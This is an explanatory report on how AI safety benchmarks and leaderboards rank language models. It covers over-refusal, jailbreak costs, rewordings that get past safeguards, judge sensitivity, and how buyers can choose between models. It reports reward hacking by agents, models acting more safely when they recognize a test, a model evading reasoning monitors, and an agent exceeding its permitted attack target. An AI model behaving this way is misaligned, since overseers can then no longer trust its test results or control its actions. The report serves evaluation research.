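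A model can become less capable and less safe at the same time. In *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had AI agents train language models, with instructions that didn't mention safety. After a second round of training, one model scored lower on capability tests, and its StrongREJECT score, which measures harmful help, rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

### Three traits behind eight benchmarks

The best evidence for common traits comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by two independent researchers and two at the UK AI Security Institute. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 prompts in all. The benchmarks test chatbots' answers rather than agents' actions.

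Item response theory comes from educational testing. It resembles the model that Recht and colleagues proposed for ImageNet, with one number for each AI model's level θ and one for each prompt's difficulty b. It adds a third number, a, for how sharply the prompt separates models above and below that level:

chance of a safe answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model exactly at a prompt's difficulty gives a safe answer half the time. A model one unit above that difficulty does so 73% of the time if a is 1, and 95% if a is 3. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's level separately on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could produce the correlations between benchmarks, to the 134 models with complete scores.

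One trait explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. In the train-before-test study, a single number explained 70% of the variation between released models on 24 ability benchmarks. The methods and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but a single score seems to summarize safety less well than it summarizes ability.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first trait refusal strictness. Models high on it refuse more of the harmful requests in HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third test, but also more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard that sound dangerous. The second trait is truthfulness, and the third is contextual harm, which covers one test of harmful requests and one on health. If the scores follow bell curves, the formula used earlier for the probit line gives the share of model pairs that two scores would rank in opposite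 orders.

| Scores compared | Correlation | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 15% |
| Refusal strictness and contextual harm | 0.65 | 27% |
| Refusal strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | 50% |
| HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard | About −0.7 | 75% |

The top row supports the view that safety scores reflect common traits. SORRY-Bench adds little information once a model's HarmBench score is known, so including both in a leaderboard mostly gives strict refusal more weight. The third row supports the view that we have to name the harm, because a model's strictness doesn't help predict its truthfulness.

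The number of traits is less certain than the 77% figure might suggest. Some statistical criteria favored three traits and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say there is firm evidence only for at least two. They also chose the traits' names themselves, to summarize which tests go together. Because they used only eight benchmarks, the traits depend on which ones they chose, and they might have found more traits if they had included tests of prompt injection or rule-breaking by agents.

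Models can be ranked separately on strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Combining these into a single ranking requires deciding how much each trait matters, except when comparing two models where one is better on all three. The cost of testing isn't a good reason to publish only one number, because a small set of prompts gives similar rankings. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 25 prompts for each trait, and these 75 prompts ranked new models much as the full set did, with correlations of 0.94 for strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm.

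### Good scores from refusing too much

HarmBench is also the test behind the Microsoft safety leaderboard described at the start. Because HarmBench scores have a strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard scores, the models at the top of such a ranking tend to be those that refuse harmless requests most often. The company with a chat service for patients could end up with a model that won't discuss an overdose with a worried parent.

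An average over several tests can hide the fact that models rank differently on each one. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 90%. A leads by 10 points on refusals, but B leads by 87.5 to 77.5 when the two scores are weighted equally. A has the higher average only if refusing harmful requests counts more than three times as much as answering harmless ones. A service that helps with chemistry homework and one that designs laboratory procedures could reasonably choose different weights, and so different models.

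Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing harmless requests counts in a model's favor, makes an average of the tests much more consistent. But that average ranks models by strictness, and few buyers want the strictest model. Buyers who want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones have to look at both scores, because those two goals usually conflict.

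Published rankings measure safety in different ways. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at a standard, ran 24 models on five benchmarks, including one on refusals of harmless requests. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) averages six tests of high-risk behavior into a Risk Index, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Scale Labs ranks models by how readily they produce harmful content and prints each model's over-refusal score in parentheses, but that score doesn't affect the ranking.

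### Three public trackers

Three organizations launched or updated public comparisons of model safety in the second half of 2026. They measure different things.

| Tracker | What it measures | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals | Closed models through their developers' own services; open models without safety filters |
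| FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard | The cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for weapons or cyberattacks | Safeguards as a whole, including filters and monitors |
| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | Separate scores for each hazard, from chemical misuse to cheating on tasks | Safeguards against misuse, and agents' behavior in ordinary work |

The first of these is the closest to a general safety ranking, but it is deliberately narrow. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the ranking covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. It scores models on both harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, so a model can't come first just by refusing everything.

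*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran on four models in July 2026, and proposes a minimum standard. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques and another 500 with expert guidance. It called an attack universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of the random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. From these counts, FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its tools would spend about $58 to find a universal attack on Grok, $278 for Gemini, and more than $14,000 for either of the other two, if one exists.

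The gap between 63 and 18 is about five standard errors, so the order of Grok and Gemini is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test can't determine which of the top two models ranks higher. It also doesn't measure attacks that work on half of the requests, because those don't count as universal.

Even this ranking depends on the type of harm. Experts found ten universal attacks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more vulnerable. A buyer worried about biological weapons should therefore prefer Grok 4.5, but one worried about cyberattacks has no such reason to upgrade.

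Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both Li and colleagues' study and the FAR.AI team's. It did almost as well as the leaders on AgentHarm, where requests for harmful tasks are undisguised, but the FAR.AI team broke its safeguards with few resources. A model can therefore be good at refusing plain harmful requests but bad at resisting a determined attacker.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports each hazard separately. For misuse, it gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For reward hacking, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. Lower is better for each hazard.

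| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

All three columns put the models in the same order, including the one for reward hacking, which has little to do with refusing requests. This supports the view that careful developers do well on every safety measure, since three unrelated rankings of three models would match only one time in 36. But the chemical and biological tests are very similar, so their agreement is not surprising. Two of the models also come from the same developer and are less than a point apart on two of the hazards.

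FAR.AI and Gray Swan also agree on the order of two developers, with OpenAI's models ahead of Google's in both July and November, although they tested different versions. FAR.AI found no universal attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, while 2.3% of Gray Swan's attempts to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded. These results would be compatible even for one model, because an attack that works on one request may fail on most others.

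Artificial Analysis tests open models without safety filters because someone with bad intentions can download a model and run it that way. This affects how open models compare with closed ones. The approach suits a regulator asking how much harm releasing a model could do. But as with Microsoft's ranking, a company that adds filters may find an open model safer than it ranks.

Comparing only open models avoids this problem. In December 2026, Arena published a ranking of 15 open models working as agents on dangerous requests drawn from real users' conversations. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), gives compliance rates from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. On average, the models complied with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of cyberattack requests, so they were safer on some harms than others. A bank choosing among the 15 would still need each model's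 own score on fraud.

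## Does the safety order survive a change in how the test is run?

Even a buyer who cares about only one harm, such as fraud, has to rely on testers to decide how to word the requests, whether to leave filters on and which answers count as harmful. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety test that organizations apply consistently to the leading models. The tests differ in their judges, the kinds of attack they cover and the number of attempts they allow an attacker. As with prompt templates, a testing choice can change the safety order only if it affects one model more than another.

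### The judge

Most safety tests rely on a judge model to label each answer harmful or safe. Judges make mistakes, but mistakes alone do not change the order. Suppose a judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. Then:

measured harmful rate = f + (s − f) × true harmful rate

If the judge catches the same share of harmful answers (s) and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones (f) for every model, and s is larger than f, the safer model always gets the lower measured rate. The order can change only if s or f differs between models. Suppose 20% of model A's answers are harmful and 15% of model B's. If the judge catches 66% of A's harmful answers and 90% of B's, and never flags a harmless one, A scores 13.2% and B scores 13.5%, so A looks slightly safer. A 24-point gap in catch rates is possible. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are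 Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, cites work by Francisco Eiras and colleagues in which small changes in the style of answers raised a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 points.

Zhang's own experiment gave the judge 12 versions of its instructions, which worded the same definition of harm differently. Some asked the judge to assess an answer claim by claim, and some told it that it was a safety expert. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied all 12 to six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from incidental phrasing, and even versions meant to be equivalent differed by up to 20 points.

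The order changed much less. Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.89, so switching from one version of the instructions to another changed the order of only 5% or 6% of model pairs on average. Under all 12 versions, DeepSeek was the least safe and MiniMax M2 was the safest or tied for safest. Claude Sonnet swapped places with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, but no other pairs swapped. Claude Sonnet was judging its own answers, which is another reason to be unsure of its rank.

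First place in the ranking was less stable than last place. Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two of the 12 versions of the judge's instructions produced different orders for a pair of models. This happened in 51.5% of resamples for MiniMax and GPT-4.1, but in at most 1% for last-placed DeepSeek and any other model. The test is demanding because 12 versions give many chances for a difference. These results support the view that clear differences in safety survive a change in the judge's instructions.

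Much of the variation in scores also came from copyright requests. The six models' average harmful rate differed by about 12 points between the most lenient and the strictest judge instructions. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, enough to account for about 10 of those 12. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, so the wording of the judge's instructions matters less to a buyer who is worried about weapons rather than copyright.

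Changing the judge model may matter more. When three models shared the judging, average tau fell to 0.74. But each judge used different instructions, and one used all the versions that had been strictest with Claude Sonnet, so the drop could have come from the judges, the wording, or both. No one checked the labels by hand either, so we don't know which instructions gave the most accurate results.

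One remedy is to give the judge a checklist for each request. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Binary Labels* for DiagSafe, a safety test in English and Chinese. Their main judge matched expert labels on 95% of 236 answers when it had the checklists and on 87% when it had only general instructions. With the checklists, any two of three judge models agreed on at least 93% of answers.

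### Ambiguous answers

Small language models, which can run on phones and other devices, often respond to dangerous requests with incoherent or irrelevant answers that are neither harmful nor refusals. Many tests score a harmful answer 0, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a safe one 1, then average the scores. Suppose model A's answers are 50% safe, 40% ambiguous and 10% harmful, while model B's are 60% safe, 10% ambiguous and 30% harmful.

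| Score for an ambiguous answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 65 |
| 1 | 90 | 70 |

A leads whenever an ambiguous answer counts for more than a third of a safe one.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) found that the way ambiguous answers are counted can move a model's safety rank by several places. They re-ranked 26 models with at most 4 billion parameters, counting ambiguous answers as harmful, as safe, as something in between, or not at all. For 16 of the models, they also compared two judges. With GPT-4o as judge, 55% of those models' HarmBench answers were ambiguous, and a model's best and worst ranks were 7.4 places apart on average. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and plainly dangerous requests, 6% of answers were ambiguous and the average gap was 0.75 places. With a Llama model as judge, the average gap was 4.5 places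 on HarmBench and 1.2 on Simple Safety Tests.

These ranges include extreme choices, such as treating all nonsense as harmful, so careful evaluators would probably disagree by less. Larger models also gave far fewer ambiguous answers on another test. But for small models, the usual average can give incoherent models higher scores. A model that answers everything with nonsense scores 50%, while one that refuses 40% of dangerous requests and helps with the rest scores 40%. Few buyers would want the first model, even though its nonsense may be less dangerous.

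### The wording of the request

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 370 harmful requests from public tests and wrote each in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mix of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Every model received the same text. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer that the requester could use.

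| Form of the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | 7.6 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 18.9 |
| Paraphrase | 7.0 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| Chinese | 6.2 | 13.5 | 7.8 | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| English and Chinese mixed | 4.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Indirect question | 6.2 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| At least one of the five | 12.4 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 25.1 |

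No single form was the most dangerous for every model. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in some other form. Changing the form also made models refuse 6% to 18% of harmless requests that they had answered in the original form, so it did not simply weaken the safeguards.

Five forms give a model five chances to fail, so some of the new failures might have been random. Zhou and colleagues tested this by sending the original requests five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, at the setting that minimizes randomness. Almost all of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in wording, but neither model gave a newly unsafe answer to any of the 370 requests. Random variation between runs therefore doesn't explain those two models' new failures. The control did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most new failures. As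 in the studies of prompt format, it also can't show whether particular forms suit particular models or whether any small change would have altered the borderline answers.

GPT-4o was the safest model in all five forms. The order below it was less stable. Only one of the ten pairs of models changed places when the requests were in Chinese, but four did when the requests were indirect questions, where DeepSeek-V3 rose from last to second. Some of the indirect questions had lost their harmful meaning. The judge found that only 82% kept the original intent, compared with 92% to 94% for the other forms. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the indirect questions, which may have affected its answers to them.

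The swap in Chinese may not be a real reversal. GPT-4o-mini was 7.3 points safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original requests and 5.7 points less safe in Chinese, and both gaps are more than two standard errors. But Gemini refused less often in Chinese, 59% of the time instead of 71%, and about a third of its Chinese answers were neither refusals nor usefully harmful. Zhou and colleagues cut every answer off at 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and they acknowledge that this may have hidden harmful content that came later. With longer answers, Gemini might have lost its advantage.

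The ranking also depends on how results are counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks third on the original requests but last in the bottom row of the table. The bottom row is a better guide to the threat from someone determined to get a harmful answer, because that person can keep rewording the request. An average over the forms of a request is closer to what a single attempt achieves.

### Requests inside longer tasks

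DiagSafe provides stronger evidence of reversals. Its first part, DiagBase, has 2,401 prompts, including plain harmful requests, conversations over several messages and well-known jailbreak templates. Its second part, DiagAttack, has 1,088 prompts that place plain requests from DiagBase inside longer writing or analysis tasks. All 11 models in the main experiment gave unsafe answers 1.9 to 8.4 times as often on DiagAttack as on DiagBase. Li, Huang and colleagues later tested five newer models.

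| Model | Unsafe answers, DiagBase | Unsafe answers, DiagAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.3% | 20.2% |
| Hy4-Preview | 3.9% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.8% | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 20.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 14.9% | 53.5% |

GLM-5.3 was less safe than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the first part by almost 4 points, but safer on the second by more than 26. The first gap is nearly five standard errors and the second more than 13, so chance is not a plausible explanation. GLM-5.3 also overtook Hy4-Preview on the second part. However, the researchers could not switch off GLM-5.3's reasoning, while the other four models answered without reasoning. GLM-5.3 may therefore have overtaken both models because reasoning helps a model notice a harmful request inside a longer task, not because it is better at this under equal conditions.

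Two models in the main experiment reversed order without that difference, within the category of violent and illegal activities. Gemma-4-31B gave unsafe answers to 18.0% of DiagBase prompts in that category, and Kimi-K2.6 to 6.9%. On DiagAttack, Gemma's rate was 43.3% and Kimi's was 54.6%. If the prompts are spread evenly over the benchmark's 84 types of harm, both gaps are more than two standard errors. A company whose users paste in long documents could therefore choose the wrong model by comparing answers to short requests.

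Familiar templates made some models less safe and hardly changed others, but MiniMax-M3 gave fewer unsafe answers with them than without, possibly because a well-known template is itself a warning sign. Language and conversation length had more uniform effects. Most models were slightly less safe in Chinese than in English, and unsafe answers became more common as a conversation went on. This increase was most visible in models that were already less safe, which would tend to widen the gaps between models and preserve their order.

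### New prompts for guardrails

Some companies use a guardrail model, which checks requests before they reach the main model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of these on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-1B fell from 60.9% to 51.0% and ranked first on the new prompts. For the nine guardrails with published scores on both sets, tau between the rankings is 0.06, so the public ranking barely predicted the new one.

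Young suggests that some guardrails may have seen the public prompts in training, though he notes that this is unproven. The new prompts also differed in kind, since many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Hundreds of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 93% on the new set, far above every real guardrail. The two guardrails that did best on the new set also misjudged more than a third of the harmless prompts in the whole study, so they may have risen partly because they block too much.

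### Safeguards on or off

A comparison can also depend on which safeguards are running. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test using requests for help evading the screening of biological materials. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. With all the safeguards on, every version tested refused. The unfiltered test revealed a weakness in the model that a test of the full product would have missed, but on its own it would have exaggerated the risk to the public. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

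### Models that recognize a test

In all of these cases, testers changed something that they could see. Test recognition, a model's detecting that it is being evaluated, can change the results without their knowledge. If a model behaves more safely when it recognizes a test, its score will be too high. The effect on a comparison of two models is:

lead on the test = lead in use + (leader's gain from recognition − rival's gain from recognition)

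Suppose model A recognizes a quarter of the test items, which raises its rate of safe answers on those items by 20 percentage points and its overall score by 5 points. Model B recognizes none of the items.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers in use | 88% | 90% | −2 points |
| Gain from recognition | 5 points | 0 | +5 points |
| Safe answers on the test | 93% | 90% | +3 points |

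A buyer who trusts the test will choose the less safe model. The difference between the two models' gains in measured safety depends on how often each recognizes a test and how much its behavior then changes.

### How often models recognize tests

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and collected three answers to each. A judge then looked for signs that the model had identified the prompt as a test.

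| Model | Any sign | Explicit statement or change of strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.17% |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.13% |

If a model changed its behavior only when it showed a sign of recognizing the test, recognition could alter its score by at most 6.1 points, or 0.2 if only the clear cases count. But models may recognize tests without saying so. Heidari and colleagues also found that patterns of activity inside all six models differed between test prompts and ordinary conversations. These patterns hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. The difference may partly reflect the style of the prompts, since test questions and casual chats look different.

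The leading models seem to recognize tests much more often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found signs of recognition in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. That figure comes from different tests, so it can't be compared directly with those in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which would make recognition harder to count. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

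### What recognition does to behavior

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model safer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests with different cues added. With no cue, the models complied with 18.0% of requests on average. Telling them that someone would grade the answer reduced this to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better on tests, but telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. Both statements may just have made the models more careful.

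Recognizing a test appeared to make one model, Llama-3.1-8B, behave less safely. When Nayan and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to resemble its response to a test, it complied with harmful requests more often. Altering the activity in the opposite direction made it comply less often. A test could therefore make such a model look less safe than it is in use.

The effects varied greatly between models. One cue reduced a model's compliance by 44.3 points, while most effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Differences of that size could easily reverse the order of two models if the ordinary features of a test had the same effect as an explicit statement. But the study added cues to test prompts and did not observe the models in use. The models best at telling test transcripts from real ones were the least affected by the cues, even after the researchers allowed for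 model size, so a buyer cannot assume that the model best at recognizing tests has the most inflated score.

### Whether recognition has reversed a ranking

The evidence so far shows that two models could swap ranks between a safety test and real use because one of them recognized the test, but none of these studies shows that this has happened. To show it, researchers would need to measure both models in both settings and establish that recognition caused the change.

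In the closest comparison, two OpenAI models kept the same safety order across two tests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra showed about half as many signs of serious misbehavior as Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

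The simulation was closer to ordinary work than the first test, but Astra may have recognized it as a test too. OpenAI says that test recognition limits what its alignment results show about behavior in other settings. Only a very large recognition effect could reverse a lead of 48 points. Even if Astra had recognized the first test in 41% of runs, and would otherwise have misbehaved in all of them, it would still have misbehaved less often than Sol. But a lead of 3 points could come entirely from recognition, even if the model recognized only one test item in twenty.

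## Rules for choosing a model when rankings disagree

A buyer who knows how far scores can move between a test and real use can calculate how far the test winner could fall short of the best model in real use. If no model's score moves by more than e points, the winner can lose at most e and a rival can gain at most e. The rival scored no higher than the winner on the test, so it can end up at most 2e points ahead, and selection regret is at most 2e. Any lead the winner had over that rival on the test is subtracted from this limit, so a lead of more than 2e cannot reverse.

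This bound is often far too high, because a change that affects every model equally doesn't alter their order. Models lost about 11 to 14 points on the rebuilt ImageNet, so setting e to 14 would allow a regret of 28. But their losses differed by at most about 3 points, so the regret could not exceed about 3. Khosravi and Huo (2026) prove a similar result in *Which LLM for Which Work?* for a company that assigns models to several kinds of work. Adding the same amount to every model's quality on one kind of work never changes the best assignment, but adding it to only one model's quality can.

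A test of ordinary use can't show how much more one model's results will change than another's under other conditions. Finding out requires testing the models in those conditions too, and the rankings may then disagree.

### Three models in three conditions

Suppose a company expects 80% of its requests to be ordinary, 10% to come from users who keep pressing for a harmful answer, and 10% to be agent work. The table gives invented rates of harmful outcomes per 1,000 requests for three models.

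| Model | Ordinary use | Sustained pressure | Agent work | Average weighted by usage | Worst rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 | 16 | 6.2 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 20 | 13.6 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 24 | 18 | 8.2 | 24 | 4 |

A ranks first on the static test of ordinary use and has the lowest average. B has the lowest worst-case rate. C has the smallest maximum regret, because its rates are only 3, 4 and 2 above the best model's in the three conditions. If the company rules out any model with a rate above 25, B and C remain, and C has the lower average.

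Between ordinary use and sustained pressure, A's rate rises by 28 and B's by 8, a difference of 20. A led B by 10 on the test, so the regret from choosing A can be at most 20 minus 10, or 10. The actual regret under pressure is 10, the most the bound allows.

Each model does worse than each of the others in at least one of the three conditions, so the company can't eliminate any of them without a decision rule. According to the lecture notes *Decision-making under ignorance*, no such rule has every property one might want.

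### Averages when usage is uncertain

The weighted average is the natural rule for a company that knows how its service is used and considers all harms equally serious. Dominitz and Manski (2024) say in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* that averaging may appeal to someone with a credible basis for the weights, but not otherwise. A new service has no usage records to base weights on, and more people may start pressuring the model once they hear that pressure works.

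However, the company may not need exact weights. If agent work stays at 10% of requests, A has the lowest average until pressure makes up 32% of requests. C is best between 32% and 59%, and B is best above 59%. If the company expects pressure to make up between 5% and 20% of requests, it can choose A without a more exact estimate.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, generalizes this calculation as the sign-flip radius, the smallest change in the weights that erases a lead. A's lead over C disappears when 22 percentage points of usage move from ordinary requests to pressure. (Huang counts both the weight removed and the weight added, which gives a radius of 0.44.)

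For the leaders on SWE-bench Verified, chance was a bigger problem than the choice of how to weight the test's 12 software projects. Weighting the projects equally put an entry with 78.8% ahead of two that had tied at 79.2%. But among the 45 pairs of entries in the top ten, Huang found only one whose comparison clearly depended on the weights, and 39 that were too close to call.

Sinn (1980) argues that someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should treat them as equal. Equal weights favor C, with an average of 15.7 against 16.0 for A and 17.3 for B. But the answer depends on how the company divides the conditions. If it splits agent work into email and coding, and the rates are the same for both, equal weights on the four conditions favor A by 16.0 to 16.25.

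### The smallest worst case

Choosing the model whose worst rate across conditions is lowest doesn't require weighting the conditions. This rule makes most sense when an adversary, such as someone trying to get around the safeguards, can choose the condition.

Dominitz and Manski note that the statistician Leonard Savage called this rule "ultrapessimistic". In the example, the rule selects B, which causes 13.6 harmful outcomes per 1,000 requests under the expected usage, more than twice as many as A. Choosing B may still be justified if attackers could come to dominate the traffic, or if what they obtain is much worse than other harms.

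Another disadvantage of the rule compared with the average is that the choice can change when every model's rate shifts by the same amount. Suppose agent work is harder than the company thought, which adds 20 to every model's rate on it. The worst rates become 36 for A, 40 for B and 38 for C, so the company would switch from B to A, although the gaps between the models haven't changed.

### The smallest maximum regret

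In 1951 Savage proposed minimizing the largest regret instead. A model's regret is how much worse it does than the best model in the same condition, so a change that affects all models equally doesn't alter the choice. Dominitz and Manski favor this rule when the future may not resemble the past, since a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best available whatever happens. C isn't the best model in any condition, but it never leads to more than 4 extra harmful outcomes per 1,000 compared with the best model in that condition.

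This rule is also pessimistic, because it counts only the largest regret. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) describes a milder version that gives the largest regret a weight of α and the smallest a weight of 1 − α. A and B then score 10α and C scores 2 + 2α, so C is the choice whenever α is above one quarter, which doesn't require extreme pessimism.

A more serious objection is that adding a model nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Gray's *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance* compares eight rules and finds that only this one has the problem. Suppose the company adds model D, with rates of 40, 10 and 40. The best rate under pressure is now 10, so the largest regret becomes 14 for C but stays at 10 for B. Under this rule, the company should now choose B, even though D's largest regret is 38.

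If the company would never deploy D, then D's results are a weak reason to switch from C, even if they show what is possible under pressure and mean that C's buyer gives up more than it seemed. The company can guard against this by listing only models it would be willing to use, and by checking whether removing any one of them changes the choice. In the original example, C remains the choice if either A or B is removed.

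All these rules also depend on which conditions someone thought to test. Without the results under pressure, A would be best in both remaining conditions, so it would be the choice under every rule.

The company could also split its traffic between models. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of statistical decision-making, describes work showing that minimizing the maximum regret often leads to splits like this. Here, sending one in eleven requests, chosen at random, to B and the rest to C would reduce the maximum regret from 4 to 3.6.

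### Ceilings and unequal harms

A ceiling suits a company that considers some rates unacceptable whatever the benefits elsewhere. It is also the only one of these rules that can reject every model. But someone who has seen the results can get any of the three models by choosing the ceiling:

| Ceiling on every rate | Choice |
|---|---|
| 30 or higher | A |
| 24 to just under 30 | C |
| 20 to just under 24 | B |
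| Below 20 | None |

The safest approach is to set the ceiling before testing and base it on something outside the comparison, such as the rate of harm from the service the model will replace. Song and colleagues, who measured how much models' scores vary between system prompts, recommend requiring stability first and then choosing the model with the best average. However, they grade each model's stability relative to the others tested, so about a quarter of the models always get the top grade, even if all of them are unstable.

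Showing that a model is below a ceiling also takes a very long test when its measured rate is close to that ceiling. If C's rate of 24 comes from 1,000 requests, its standard error is about 5. If C's true rate is 24, the test would need about 94,000 requests to put C two standard errors below a ceiling of 25.

So far the example has treated a rude reply and a dangerous dose as equally bad. The company can correct this by multiplying each rate by the severity of the harm before applying a rule. If harms under pressure are more than 4.3 times as serious as the others, the choice under the weighted average changes from A to C. Above 14.5 times, it changes to B. People will disagree about the right multiple, but those who put it between 5 and 14 will agree on C. Under the worst-case rule, counting harms in agent work double changes the choice from B to A.

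### Choosing within the leading group

If the rates for ordinary use come from 1,000 requests per model, A's lead of 3 over C has a standard error of 2.6, so it could easily be due to chance. B is 10 behind A, with a standard error of 3.7, which leaves A and C as the leading group. The company can choose between them on other grounds, such as price or C's better results under pressure.

This approach assumes that any differences within the group are too small to matter, but a short test or a strict confidence level can leave very different models in the same group. In Xu and colleagues' analysis of SWE-bench Verified, raising the confidence level from 80% to 99% enlarges the leading tier from 13 entries to 29.

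A buyer can instead decide how much quality to give up for a lower price, then choose the cheapest model within that margin of the best. Huang calculated that, on a customer-service test, o4-mini becomes a better choice than Claude 3.7 Sonnet if the buyer would give up at least about 5 percentage points of success to save a dollar per conversation.

### Different models for different tasks

The company could also use B for requests made under pressure and A for everything else. This would reduce the average from 6.2 to 5.2. But the company would have to recognize pressure during the conversation, and users who apply pressure may begin with ordinary requests. If it misses half the requests made under pressure and wrongly sends a tenth of ordinary requests to B, the average rises to 6.5, which is worse than using A alone. Agent work is easier to recognize, since the company connects the tools,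 but A is already the best model for it.

Khosravi and Huo found a similar gap between the potential and actual benefit on 150 paid programming tasks. Choosing a model for each price range earned about $1,000 more than using the best single model. Choosing the right model for every task would have earned another $35,000, but would have required knowing the results in advance.

### Choosing with data from other domains

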